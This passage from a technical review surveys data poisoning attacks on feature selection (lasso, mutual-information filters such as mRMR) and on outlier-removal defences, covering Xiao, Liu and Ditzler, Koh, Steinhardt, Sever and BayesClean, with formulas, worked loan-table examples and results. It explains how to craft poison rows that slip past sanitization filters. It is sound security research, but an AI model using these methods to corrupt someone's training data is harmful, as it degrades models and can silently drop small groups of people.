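The attack handles this by refitting the model after each change to a poison row. The attacker trains on the clean rows plus all the current poison rows, computes the gradient for one poison row, and moves that row while keeping its values within the permitted range. The attacker then retrains and repeats this for the next poison row, cycling through them until W stops changing. Each refit updates the set of selected columns, so a wrong prediction about which column would enter affects only one step. But the gradient still contains no information about a column just short of selection, and the search can stop at a local maximum.

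### Results on malicious PDF files

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. PDF files describe their contents with keywords, and the features were the counts of 114 of these keywords in each file. The researchers averaged the results over five random pairs of training and test sets, with 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing. They capped every count at 20 and divided it by 20, because without a cap an attacker could insert any number of keywords and influence training at will.

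The budget is the share of poison files in the final training set, so 20% means 75 poison files added to 300 clean ones. At that level, the lasso's test error rose from about 2% to 20%. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. A cruder attack, which copied random training files and flipped their labels, did far less damage.

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a substitute set of 300 other files, so keeping the training data secret would have given little protection here.

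To measure the effect on selection, Xiao and colleagues used a stability index that Ludmila Kuncheva devised in 2007. It compares two sets of k columns from a table with d columns. If the sets share s columns, the index is

(s·d − k²) / (k(d − k))

Two random sets share k²/d columns on average, which gives an index of zero. With d = 114 and k = 30, that average is 7.9, so sharing 8 of 30 columns gives an index of only 0.005. Sharing 19 gives 0.50, sharing all 30 gives 1, and sharing none gives −0.36.

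When Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poison, the lasso's index fell to nearly zero with less than 5% poisoning, or about 15 files. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge regression was more robust. They conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but the index shows only that the original selection is lost, not that the attacker can choose what replaces it. The attack was designed only to raise W, not to select particular keywords.

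The error figures also don't isolate the effect of selection. In an embedded method, the poison changes both which columns are selected and the coefficients of those columns. To separate the two effects, one could select columns on the poisoned data and then train on clean rows, but Xiao and colleagues report no such test.

They attribute ridge regression's advantage to its keeping more columns and spreading the weight more evenly, which gives each training row less influence on the selection. For example, suppose two nearly identical columns have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the label. With λ = 0.1, the lasso gives them coefficients of 0.40 and 0. If an attacker raises the second column's correlation with the label from 0.49 to 0.51, the coefficients become 0 and 0.41, so the lasso swaps one column for the other. With the same λ, ridge regression's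 coefficients change from 0.28 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.28, so both columns keep a substantial weight.

Sparse methods are often described as robust, and Xiao and colleagues explain the apparent conflict in terms of bias and variance. Choosing few columns makes a model less sensitive to random variation between samples but increases its systematic error. Poisoning also adds systematic error, which doesn't average out. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

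*Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) reports, in its review of earlier work, that experiments showed detectors could easily find the poison rows this attack produces. Frederickson and colleagues responded in 2018 by adding a penalty to the attack's objective to keep poison rows close to clean ones. A pipeline that removes outliers before selecting columns might have weakened the original attack, but the PDF experiment had no such step.

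### Promoting and suppressing chosen columns

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) gives the attacker more precise aims. The attacker knows the model, sees the whole dataset and changes existing values instead of adding rows. The attacker sorts the features into three groups and tries to shrink the coefficients in the first, enlarge those in the second and, to attract less attention, leave those in the third unchanged. Separate caps limit the overall size of the changes to the labels and to the features.

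They also dealt differently with the point where a coefficient is zero. The lasso problem stays the same if each |β_i| in the penalty becomes a new variable u_i with the constraint −u_i ≤ β_i ≤ u_i. Li, Lai and Cui then replace the constraints with a barrier, the term

−(1/t) Σ log(u_i² − β_i²)

which grows without limit as β_i approaches ±u_i. The new problem is smooth, and its solution approaches the lasso's as t increases. With X for the feature matrix and y for the labels, the implicit function theorem now gives

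∂β/∂y = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹ Xᵀ

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(t(u_i² + β_i²)). For a selected column, this entry vanishes as t grows. For a dropped column it becomes very large and pushes the derivative towards zero.

Choosing t therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing the sharpness of the sigmoid in the outlier example. Suppose the earlier column has a correlation of 0.15 and the problem is scaled so that the lasso still selects columns above 0.2. With t = 100, the smoothed coefficient is 0.04 instead of 0, and it rises by 0.40 per unit of correlation, so the attacker can tell which way to change the correlation. With t = 10,000, the coefficient is below 0.001, which is closer to the real lasso, but it rises by only 0.02 per unit.

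Li, Lai and Cui tried the attack on 60 petrol samples, predicting each sample's octane rating from its light spectrum at 401 wavelengths. They used a single random split, with 48 samples for training and 12 for testing. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths and brought in two whose coefficients had been zero. On the test data, r-squared, the share of the variation that the model explains, fell from 0.979 to 0.694. The test set was small, and they did not compare the attack with random changes of the same size. Still, the example shows that an attacker can steer the selection towards chosen columns, which the PDF experiment did not show.

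The same method works for the group lasso, which keeps or drops whole groups of columns, and for the sparse group lasso, which can also drop single columns within a group. In a simulation with 30 sensors and four signal sources, an attack on the group lasso hid one source and made a false one appear. In a climate example, the sparse group lasso predicted temperatures in Brazil from records at 403 ocean locations. Changing each value by at most 0.2 lowered r-squared from 0.55 to 0.37. The clean model gave the most weight to a location just off the Brazilian coast, and the attack shifted that weight to a different part of the ocean. Such an attack could matter even if predictions stayed accurate, because analysts often use selected columns to explain an outcome.

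### How much an attacker gains from seeing the data

Keeping the training data secret hardly helped in the PDF experiment, but Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that for other data, secrecy can determine whether an attack succeeds. They compare two attackers who both know the selection algorithm and the probability distribution of the data. The data-aware attacker sees the actual training set before adding k poison rows, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose the rows without seeing it. A cap on the size of each poison row stops a single extreme row from dominating. An attacker wins if the poison changes which columns the lasso selects.

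The theorem holds for any number of poison rows k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂ between 0 and 1, such as 1% and 99%. For each such choice, there is a selection problem with normally distributed data on which the lasso finds the correct columns with high probability when there is no poison. On that problem, no data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above ε₁, but some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

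In a finite sample, every irrelevant column has some accidental correlation with the label. The proof relies on the few columns whose correlation is almost strong enough for the lasso to select them. Deng and colleagues call a column unstable if k poison rows are enough to make the lasso select it. The probability that a given irrelevant column is unstable is small but doesn't depend on the number of columns, so a wide enough table almost certainly contains an unstable one. For example, if each of 5,000 irrelevant columns independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unstable, the chance that at least one is unstable is over 99%.

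A data-aware attacker looks for that column and puts all the poison into it. A data-oblivious attacker has to guess, and since all the irrelevant columns have the same distribution, every guess is equally poor. Targeting them all at once doesn't work either because, with a cap on each row, poison spread over many columns shifts each one only slightly.

Each poison row has a 1 in the target column, zeros in all other columns and a label of 1. The lasso selects a column when the column's values, each multiplied by the model's error on that row, add up to more than a threshold. Each poison row raises this sum by exactly 1, so a column that is 3.5 short of the threshold needs four rows. Both attackers in the experiments used these rows, so they differed only in how well they could choose the target.

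Deng and colleagues first tested the attack on 300 simulated rows with 500,000 columns. They varied the share of rows the attacker could see from 0% to 100% and counted how many poison rows the attack needed. An attacker who saw no rows needed many more than one who saw all of them. The pattern was similar for two sets of gene measurements, one with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes and the other with 171 patients and 5,748 genes. In these datasets, even an attacker who knew half the data could not identify the most unstable gene. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each pixel is a column, the number of poison rows needed fell much faster as the attacker learned more. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to MNIST's lower noise.

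This also suggests why secrecy made so little difference in the PDF experiment. That attack tried to raise the error in general, and presumably exploited relationships between keywords and malware that hold in any sample of such files, which secrecy can't hide. The theorem concerns chance patterns in one particular sample, in tables with far more columns than rows, and secrecy can hide those. The two studies also define success differently. In the theorem, the attacker succeeds if even one extra irrelevant column is selected, even if predictions barely change.

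Deng and colleagues see a practical use for the result when several organisations train a model jointly, using cryptographic methods that hide each one's data from the others. A malicious participant is then data-oblivious with respect to everyone else's rows. Unlike ordinary security through obscurity, this protection doesn't depend on keeping the algorithm secret. But the theorem only shows that suitable problems exist, so an organisation would have to check whether its own data behave like the gene tables or like the PDF files.

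### Shifting the scores of a filter

Many filters score columns by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It uses entropy, H(F) = −Σ p(f) log p(f), where p(f) is the share of rows in which F has the value f. The mutual information of a feature F and the label Y is

I(F; Y) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F, Y)

where H(F, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if the two are independent. Estimators usually need discrete values, so analysts first sort numbers into bins.

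Suppose the bank splits debt at 13 and years in job at 5 in the loan table. All five repaid loans have low debt and all three unpaid loans have high debt, so debt determines repayment. Its mutual information with repayment is 0.954 bits, the highest value possible for this table. Three of the five borrowers with up to five years in their job repaid, as did two of the other three, so years in job has a mutual information with repayment of only 0.003 bits.

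Ranking columns by this score alone can produce a selection full of near-duplicates. The method mRMR, short for minimum redundancy maximum relevance, subtracts a penalty for overlap with the set S of columns already chosen:

J(F) = I(F; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ_{G in S} I(F; G)

mRMR builds the set greedily. It starts with the column that has the highest mutual information with the label, then adds the column with the highest J at each step, and never removes a column. A wrong first choice therefore affects every later one, because it changes which columns count as redundant.

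Liu and Ditzler describe an attacker who picks a "fake best" column and tries to raise its mutual information with the label above that of the real best column by adding as few rows as possible. Binning blocks gradients with respect to the raw values, but it also limits the number of possible combinations of the two columns and the label, so the attacker only has to decide how many rows to add for each combination. Entropy is a smooth function of these counts, so the attacker treats them as continuous, optimises them with a standard solver and rounds the result. If the fake best column still isn't ahead, the attacker allows one more row and tries again. The optimisation may have several local optima, so the solution may not be the best one.

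A small version of the attack works on the loan table. The attacker adds two repaid loans with high debt and more than five years in the job, and two unpaid loans with low debt and a shorter time in the job. The mutual information falls from 0.954 to 0.072 bits for debt and rises from 0.003 to 0.104 bits for years in job. A greedy filter would now choose years in job first.

Liu and Ditzler let the attacker use a combination only if at least one of its two column values already occurs with the same label in the clean data. In the loan table, no repaid loan has high debt, but the attacker can add one with a long job history because other repaid loans have long job histories. The attacker copies values for the other columns from random real rows.

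### Sixteen datasets and seven filters

Liu and Ditzler tested the attack on 16 public datasets with 13 to 2,000 columns. They used seven filters (mRMR, MIFS, JMI, CIFE, CMIM, ICAP and DISR), which combine relevance and redundancy in different ways. Each filter selected 15% of the columns. They measured the test error of two classifiers, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among the five most similar training rows. They averaged the errors over 30 resampled versions of the data.

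The error rose in 207 of the 224 combinations of dataset, filter and classifier. For every filter and both classifiers, the increase over the 16 datasets was statistically significant at the 1% level. For mRMR followed by a decision tree, the average error went from 14.2% to 19.2%, but the individual datasets differ widely:

| Dataset | Original rows | Added rows | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
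| wine | 134 | 54 | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| splice | 2,382 | 1,888 | 5.1% | 16.8% |
| congress | 435 | 126 | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| landsat | 4,827 | 381 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| sonar | 156 | 27 | 20.3% | 20.6% |

These results are for a strong attack, because Liu and Ditzler tried many columns as the fake best and reported errors for the one that changed the selection most. The weak effect on landsat and sonar is understandable, because a filter doesn't measure prediction error, and a different set of columns may predict equally well. On some datasets the new selection predicted better. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, poisoning mRMR on the semeion dataset lowered the error from 22.6% to 20.4%.

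The budgets are very large. For mRMR, the added rows ranged from 8% to 85% of the original number, with a median of about 34%. As a share of the final table, the measure used in the PDF experiment, the median is about 25%, more than the largest budget Xiao and colleagues tried. Liu and Ditzler say the budgets are large because their attack has to change the distribution of the data instead of pushing a few points across a decision boundary, and because the limits on allowed combinations make this harder. In a comparison on four datasets, removing those limits reduced the number of rows needed.

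Liu and Ditzler also argue that the poison rows are indistinguishable from the clean ones. The poison rows do consist mostly of familiar values, but Liu and Ditzler did not run a detector to check. Increasing the number of rows by a third could also attract attention, whatever the added rows contain.

With the greedy search that Liu and Ditzler used, all seven filters start with the column that has the highest mutual information with the label, and the attack changes that choice. Its success against all seven is therefore closer to evidence of one shared weakness than of seven separate ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (Liu and Ditzler, 2019) presented an earlier attack aimed only at mRMR. Liu and Ditzler acknowledge that a filter with a different search would need a different attack. Backward elimination, for example, starts with all the columns and removes them one at a time.

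In *Attack Transferability Against Information-Theoretic Feature Selection*, Gupta, Golota and Ditzler (2021) tested whether gradient-based attacks also work against the filters mRMR, MIFS and MIM (which ranks columns by mutual information alone). On five datasets, the injected rows significantly reduced the stability of the selection. A filter's lack of a gradient therefore doesn't protect it if an attacker can use gradients elsewhere to create the poison. But Liu and Ditzler's results for individual datasets show that a less stable selection doesn't necessarily lead to worse predictions.

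### Wrappers and recent work

Wrappers, which choose columns by training a model on many subsets, are the largest gap in the research. A limited search found no poisoning attack aimed at them, though some may exist. The adversarial work it did find on wrappers deals with evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model. Liu and Ditzler describe a wrapper by Zhang and colleagues that adds two scores for each subset, one for accuracy and one for how far an attacker would have to change a malicious input to evade the classifier. *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks* uses a filter for the same purpose, because such wrappers take too long on large datasets. These methods don't account for tampering with the training data, so a selection that makes evasion hard may still be easy to poison.

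Poisoning could plausibly work on wrappers, because a greedy wrapper builds on its first choice and an attacker who changed that choice could affect the later ones. But wrappers compare subsets by the accuracy of trained models, so the attacker has no simple count to optimise, as they would with mutual information. The attacker would probably have to run the wrapper repeatedly and observe its choices, which takes a lot of computation because every run trains many models.

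The same search found no new attack on feature selection from 2025 or 2026, only related work on poisoning models. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) represents categories as yes/no variables and optimises them as whole numbers instead of treating them as continuous. This addresses one obstacle that discrete data create for gradient attacks, but the target is a ridge regression model, not a feature selector. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) tests attacks with 5% to 20% added rows on datasets that include medical diagnosis and spam filtering. Its attack requires continuous features, so the experiments leave out the categorical columns that a real pipeline would have to encode.

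The five main studies of poisoned selection cover the following ground:

| Study | Selector | Attacker's knowledge | Outcome measured | Other preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Lasso, ridge regression, elastic net | Full training set, or similar data; selector known | Test error; stability of the selection | Counts capped at 20 and rescaled |
| Li, Lai and Cui | Lasso, group lasso, sparse group lasso | Full training set and selector | Size of chosen coefficients; r-squared | Seasonality and trend removed in the climate example |
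| Deng and colleagues | Lasso | From no rows to all rows; selector known | Whether the selection changes; poison rows needed | Columns standardised in the tests on real data |
| Liu and Ditzler | Seven filters based on mutual information | Training set; the same attack for all seven filters | Test error; stability of the selection | Values sorted into bins |
| Gupta and colleagues | MIM, MIFS, mRMR | Gradient-based attacks carried over to filters | Stability of the selection | None named in the abstract |

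The last column covers the least, and Zhu and colleagues also criticise this narrow coverage. The steps it lists put the data into a suitable form for the selector. None of these studies includes imputation or outlier removal in the attacked pipeline, though either step could weaken or strengthen the attack. For example, an outlier filter might discard the poison rows before they reach the selector, or the poison might shift the filter's cutoffs so that it discards good rows instead.

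## Outlier removal under poisoning

Outlier removal is ordinarily used to clean up accidental errors, such as the income of 400 in the loan table. It is also a common defence against poisoning, where security researchers call it data sanitization. The idea is that poison rows have to be unusual to do much harm, so a filter can discard them before training. But the standard for what counts as unusual usually has to come from a table that already contains the poison.

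### What the common rules estimate

Most outlier rules are fitted steps that score each row and discard those above a threshold. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied five such rules for classifiers. In the table below, x is a row's feature values, y is its class and μ_y is the average row of that class.

| Rule | Score of a row | What the rule estimates from the table |
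|---|---|---|
| Distance to the class centre | ‖x − μ_y‖ | The centre of each class |
| Slab | Distance from μ_y along the line that joins the two class centres | Both centres, and so the direction of the line |
| Distance to neighbours | Distance to the k-th nearest row | Where rows are dense |
| Reconstruction error | The part of x outside the table's main directions | The directions in which rows vary most |
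| Training loss | Loss under a model trained on the unfiltered table | The parameters of that model |

Poison can distort everything in the last column. It pulls a class centre towards itself, and in the slab rule it can also turn the line between the centres. If the neighbour rule uses the distance to the fifth-nearest row, six identical poison rows all score zero, because each has five neighbours in the same place. A tight cluster far from the other rows adds variation in its own direction, which may then become one of the main directions and leave the cluster with almost no reconstruction error.

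Under the training-loss rule, the model used to detect poisoned points is trained partly on those points. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues point out in *Sever* (2018) that outliers pulling the model in the same direction often end up with a lower loss than the real data.

The threshold can depend on the data too. A rule that discards the 5% of rows with the highest scores discards 5% of the rows even when the table is clean. If the poison rows score below the threshold, all the discarded rows are clean.

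### Harmful rows kept, good rows discarded

A filter can let harmful rows through or discard good ones, and a single attack can cause both. Suppose 90 of a bank's 100 past borrowers earn €40,000 and the other ten, who belong to a small group, earn €20,000. The mean is €38,000. The bank keeps every row within €19,000 of the mean, so it keeps all 100.

An attacker now adds six fake rows, each with an income of 58. The mean rises to 39.1, so the small group is 19.1 below it and the fake rows are 18.9 above it. The filter discards all ten real borrowers in the small group and keeps all six fake rows.

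Real incomes vary more than this, but the same thing can happen in real data. A small group contributes little to the mean, so if its members differ from everyone else, they are already far from the mean, and a slight shift can push them past the cutoff. The model then learns nothing about them, and the overall test score may barely change.

Koh and colleagues mention, but don't study, attacks that make a filter discard good rows. The experiments below measure error over all test rows, so they can't show whether a filter has removed a small group.

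### A fixed filter becomes a constraint

To an attacker who knows the filter, it is a set of conditions that the poison must meet. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call the set of rows that pass the filter the feasible set, F. If F doesn't depend on the poison, the attacker's problem is

max L_test(θ(D_c ∪ D_p)) over all D_p ⊆ F

where D_c is the set of clean rows and D_p the set of poison rows. Like the constraint x ≤ 7 in the earlier cutoff example, this keeps the search away from the filter's jump.

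The problem is still bilevel, and Steinhardt and colleagues simplify it in three steps. They replace the test loss with the average training loss on the clean rows, which is reasonable if the model doesn't overfit. They then add the training loss on the poison rows, which can only raise the total because losses are never negative. Finally, they assume that the filter's effect on the clean rows hardly changes the model, so they treat the pipeline as if it kept all of them. The worst case is then approximately at most

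M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

where n is the number of clean rows and L adds up the losses. The attacker is now trying to raise the same quantity that training tries to lower. If the parameters θ were fixed first, the attacker would do best to put every poison row at the single worst point in F. For every θ, therefore,

M ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

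where ε is the number of poison rows divided by n and ℓ is the loss on one row. The algorithm alternates between finding this worst point and adjusting θ in response. It produces both an upper bound on M and an actual attack. If the loss is convex, the gap between the two shrinks as the number of poison rows grows.

The formula also shows that a dataset is harder to defend when F allows rows with higher loss. With ε = 0.03, the poison adds 0.06 to the bound if the worst allowed row has a loss of 2, but 0.6 if that row has a loss of 20.

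The result, which Steinhardt and colleagues call a certificate, is only an approximate bound because the first and third steps are assumptions about the data. The third doesn't hold for a filter that discards important good rows, so the bound doesn't cover that kind of failure. In the paper's illustrations, the thresholds are at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is strict enough to make this assumption worth checking. Computing the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage rather than for guaranteeing a deployed model.

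### When the poison moves the filter

A bank has to estimate the true class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore compared an "oracle" filter, which uses the true centres, with an ordinary one that computes them from the poisoned table. Both filters combined the class-centre and slab rules, and the model was a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier.

Once the filter is fitted to the poisoned table, the feasible set determines which poison rows the attacker can add, but those rows also determine the feasible set. In the income example, a single fake income of 58 is 19.8 above the mean, so the filter discards it. Six of them pass because together they raise the mean, and six incomes of 18 pass because they lower it. But with three of each, the mean stays at 38, all six are 20 away from it, and the filter discards them all.

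A mixture of two successful attacks can therefore fail, so the set of permitted attacks is not convex. Without convexity, there is no longer a proof that the algorithm's attack will approach its bound. Steinhardt and colleagues still used the algorithm, with a special solver to find the worst combination of up to four poison locations, and reported that it often worked well in practice.

Their 2017 results cover three datasets: MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens), Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish) and IMDB (reviews labelled positive or negative). The budget is the number of added rows as a share of the clean rows, so a 30% budget means that poison makes up 23% of the final table.

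| Dataset | Clean rows | Columns | Filter | Added rows | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | Oracle | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | Fitted | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | Oracle | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | Fitted | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | Oracle | 3% | 12% | 23% |

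The 4% is the worst result among the attacks tested. The approximate upper bounds for the oracle filter were 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish.

The two MNIST-1-7 rows are the most informative comparison because they share the same data, budget and type of rule, and differ only in the source of the centres. Changing that source turns a nearly harmless attack into one that leaves the classifier not much better than guessing. The damaging attack placed almost all its poison at one point. This moved the centre of that point's class and rotated the slab, so the poison could sit far beyond the centre of the other class.

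The fitted filter was much more robust at small poisoning budgets. With up to 5% added rows, the bound on the training loss for MNIST-1-7 was still only 0.12.

On IMDB, even the oracle filter failed. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant word columns, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. Better estimates of the class centres would not fix this.

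### Concentrated poison

Koh and colleagues then asked whether an attack could get past all the common kinds of filter. Their attack places the poison rows close together, which directly defeats the neighbour rule. They prove that for some linear classifiers this concentration does not restrict the attacker. If the feasible set is fixed and convex within each class, two distinct poison rows, one per class and each copied many times, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could.

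The reason is easiest to see for a support vector machine. A row that the model already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin has no effect on training. Every other row in a given class shifts the parameters in proportion to its feature values. Replacing these rows in the class with copies of their average leaves their total effect unchanged, and if the set of permitted rows is convex, the average is also permitted. The exact number of copies may be a fraction, which the attacker has to round.

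To avoid the circularity, Koh and colleagues fit the filter to the clean data and treat it as a fixed constraint while they optimise the attack. This is sensible for a small budget. If the attacker adds 3% more rows at a single point, the mean of the table moves 2.9% of the way towards that point, though the centre of a small class can move further. For a budget of 30%, the mean moves 23% of the way, and an attack that ignored this shift would fail to exploit much of what made the fitted filter so weak on MNIST-1-7.

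They approximate the remaining bilevel problem in three ways:

- The influence attack uses the implicit-function gradient described earlier to move the poison, then brings any row that has left the feasible set back into it.
- The attack based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem, starts from the desired result. It fixes a set of harmful model parameters, then looks for permitted rows that would make those parameters the solution of the training problem. This avoids retraining the model during the search.
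- The min-max attack builds on the method of Steinhardt and colleagues and replaces the test loss with the training loss.

In these 2018 experiments, the attacks added 3% more rows and raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset, which contains spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Many earlier attacks that ignored the filters had little effect once the filters were in place, so testing with weak attacks alone would have overstated the strength of outlier removal, as with the image defences. Both datasets have thousands of word columns, so the figures don't carry over to a loan table with twenty columns.

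### Iterative filtering with a proof

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate some bad data, offers a reply to these attacks. A filter fitted to poisoned data can still come with a proof if it measures the kind of variation that poison needs in order to do damage. Sever, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, repeats the following steps:

1. Train the model on the current rows.
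2. Compute each row's gradient, which is the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v in which these gradients vary most.
4. Give each row the score τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)², where g_i is its gradient and ḡ is the average.
5. Stop if the total score is below a limit. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discard every row at or above it and start again.

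For linear regression, a row's gradient is its prediction error times its feature values. An unusual row that the model predicts well therefore has a small gradient and is of little concern.

The random cutoff makes a row's chance of removal proportional to its score. If the poison rows' scores add up to 300 and the clean rows' scores to 100, Sever removes an average of three poison rows for every clean one. On average, it removes more poison rows than clean rows as long as the poison rows account for most of the total score.

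Estimating a mean shows why limiting variance works. Suppose a share ε of the rows is poison, all at a distance R from the clean mean in the same direction. The poison shifts the mean by εR and adds roughly εR² to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows at most σ² of added variance, then R is at most σ/√ε and the shift is at most σ√ε, or a tenth of σ when 1% of the rows are poison.

The class-centre rule has no such limit. In a table with 10,000 independent columns, each with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary row is about √10,000 = 100 away from the mean. A poison row can be 100 away in a single direction without looking unusual. If 1% of the rows are at that point, they shift the mean by 1, ten times as much as the variance limit would allow. Adding columns therefore lets poison lie farther from the mean without making it easier to detect, which fits the results on IMDB.

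The theorem allows an attacker to inspect the clean sample and replace a share ε of its rows with anything at all. It requires a set of good rows, making up at least 1 − ε of the table, that meets two conditions for every possible parameter setting w:

- The gradients of the good rows have a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
- Their average is within σ√ε of the average gradient in the whole population.

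Sever then returns, with probability at least 9/10, parameters at which the slope of the population's average loss is at most γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ allows for imperfect training, and O( ) omits a constant factor. If the loss is also strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere at a rate of at least ξ, the model's average loss exceeds the best possible by at most O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ). Neither bound grows with the number of columns, though data with more columns needs more rows to meet the second condition.

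In experiments with attacks like those of Koh and colleagues, Sever had a test error of 7.4% on Enron with 1% poison, while other filters had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. Sever's error was still more than double the 3% measured without poison. On a drug-design dataset with 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, slightly below the best alternative's 1.51. The worst alternative had an error of 2.33, and the error without poison was 1.23.

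The guarantee depends on the clean data, which a bank can't examine separately from the poison. If a few clean rows have extremely large gradients, as can happen with very high incomes, σ is large and the bound may be too loose to be useful. Setting σ lower than the clean data justify makes the filter discard clean rows with extreme gradients. If the table is too small, the second condition may fail, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. Certificates from partitioned training don't rely on such assumptions.

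Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average loss over the whole population. A model could satisfy it and still predict badly for a group that makes up 4% of applicants. The theorem also allows Sever to discard that group's rows if their gradients differ from everyone else's.

### Stealthy poisoning in regression

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) tests Sever and other defences on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. The attacker therefore targets an unprotected model and tries to be inconspicuous in general, rather than to pass a particular filter.

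The poisoning budgets go up to 45% of the training rows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defend this with the example of sensors from a single supplier, where one security flaw could expose a large share of the devices. In their threat model the attacker adds rows, but in their experiments the poisoned rows replace clean ones, so the amount of clean data shrinks as the budget grows.

The attacker maximises

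α · L_val − (1 − α) · R

where L_val is the model's error on clean validation data and R is the risk of detection, with both rescaled to similar sizes. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. R is the product of the poison's losses under two copies of the clean model, one shifted up by σ and the other down by σ, where σ is now the typical size of the clean model's errors. For a single poison row with an error of e under the clean model, this works out as

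R = (e² − σ²)² / 4

The risk is zero at e = σ and e = −σ, and 16σ⁴ at e = 3σ. So the poisoned rows that are hardest to detect are about one typical error away from the clean model's predictions, where clean rows are also common. Each does little harm, but their effects can accumulate. If 30% of the rows have ordinary feature values but labels that are σ too high, a linear regression's predictions rise by 0.3σ.

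The defences work in different ways:

- TRIM repeatedly fits a model and keeps the rows with the smallest errors.
- Huber regression keeps every row but limits the influence of large errors.
- Proda fits models to many small groups of rows, refits each one to the rows it predicts best and chooses the model with the lowest error.
- DUTI uses a small set of trusted rows to find training rows that cause errors.

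Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested linear regression on four datasets, with 253 to 9,868 training rows and 13 to 88 features, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They also tested small neural networks on two of the datasets. They report each defence's "gain", the percentage by which it lowers the test error compared with no defence.

Against the stealthiest attack on linear regression (α = 0.1), most of the defences tested at first (TRIM, Huber regression and Sever) had a negative gain, meaning the model would have been better without them. Even at α = 1, some helped only when less than about 15% of the rows were poison. In an artificial example with a single feature, TRIM discarded several genuine rows and none of the poison, which left the fitted line further from the clean one than it would have been without TRIM.

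A defence can have a negative gain even when the attack did little damage. Stealthier attacks raised the unprotected model's error less, so discarding good rows could easily do more harm than the poison. The settings also made negative gains likely. Defences that need to know in advance how many rows to reject were set to reject 40%, because the budgets went up to 45%. If only 5% of the rows are poison, rejecting 40% discards good rows amounting to at least 35% of the data. A bank wouldn't know the right share to reject either, so it would face the same problem, but the results at small budgets partly reflect the 40% setting.

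For the same reason, the poor results for Sever don't contradict its theorem. The proof relies on the random cutoff and the stopping rule, not on rejecting a preset share of rows. The theorem also allows more damage as the budget grows. At ε = 0.3, √ε is 0.55, so the guarantee is weak even before multiplying by the hidden constant. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the assumptions behind such proofs usually fail in practice when attackers try to avoid detection. Their experiments show that the defence can fail at large budgets, but don't identify which assumption is responsible.

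They also propose their own defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression. For each row, this gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation s that covers both noise in the data and uncertainty about the model. BayesClean rejects rows whose labels are too far from μ, measured in units of s. As poison makes the data more scattered, s grows and the band of accepted rows widens, so the user doesn't have to choose how many rows to reject.

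In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison when it made up about 24% of the rows, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poison rows. BayesClean still removed the poison at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the rows, but it was only competitive for smaller shares and undisguised attacks. DUTI also did well, except on the smallest dataset, where it had only eight trusted rows.

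BayesClean still depends on hand-chosen constants. In the experiments, it rejected every row whose label was more than 0.5 standard deviations from the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, this rule keeps only 38% of the rows in a clean table. The condition printed in the paper, |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5s|, differs from the rule described in the text and is probably a misprint. With μ = −1 and s = 1, it would reject a row whose label matches the prediction exactly.

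The attack was not designed with BayesClean in mind, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to widen the band, since s comes from the poisoned data. The experiments also rescale every column using the mean and standard deviation of the clean training data. A real pipeline would have to compute them from the poisoned table, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave attacks on that step for future work.

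## Missing values and imputation under attack

An outlier filter flags unusual values, so it is unlikely to detect an attacker who only hides entries and leaves the rest unchanged. Hiding entries can still change a model, because the model learns from the values that remain.

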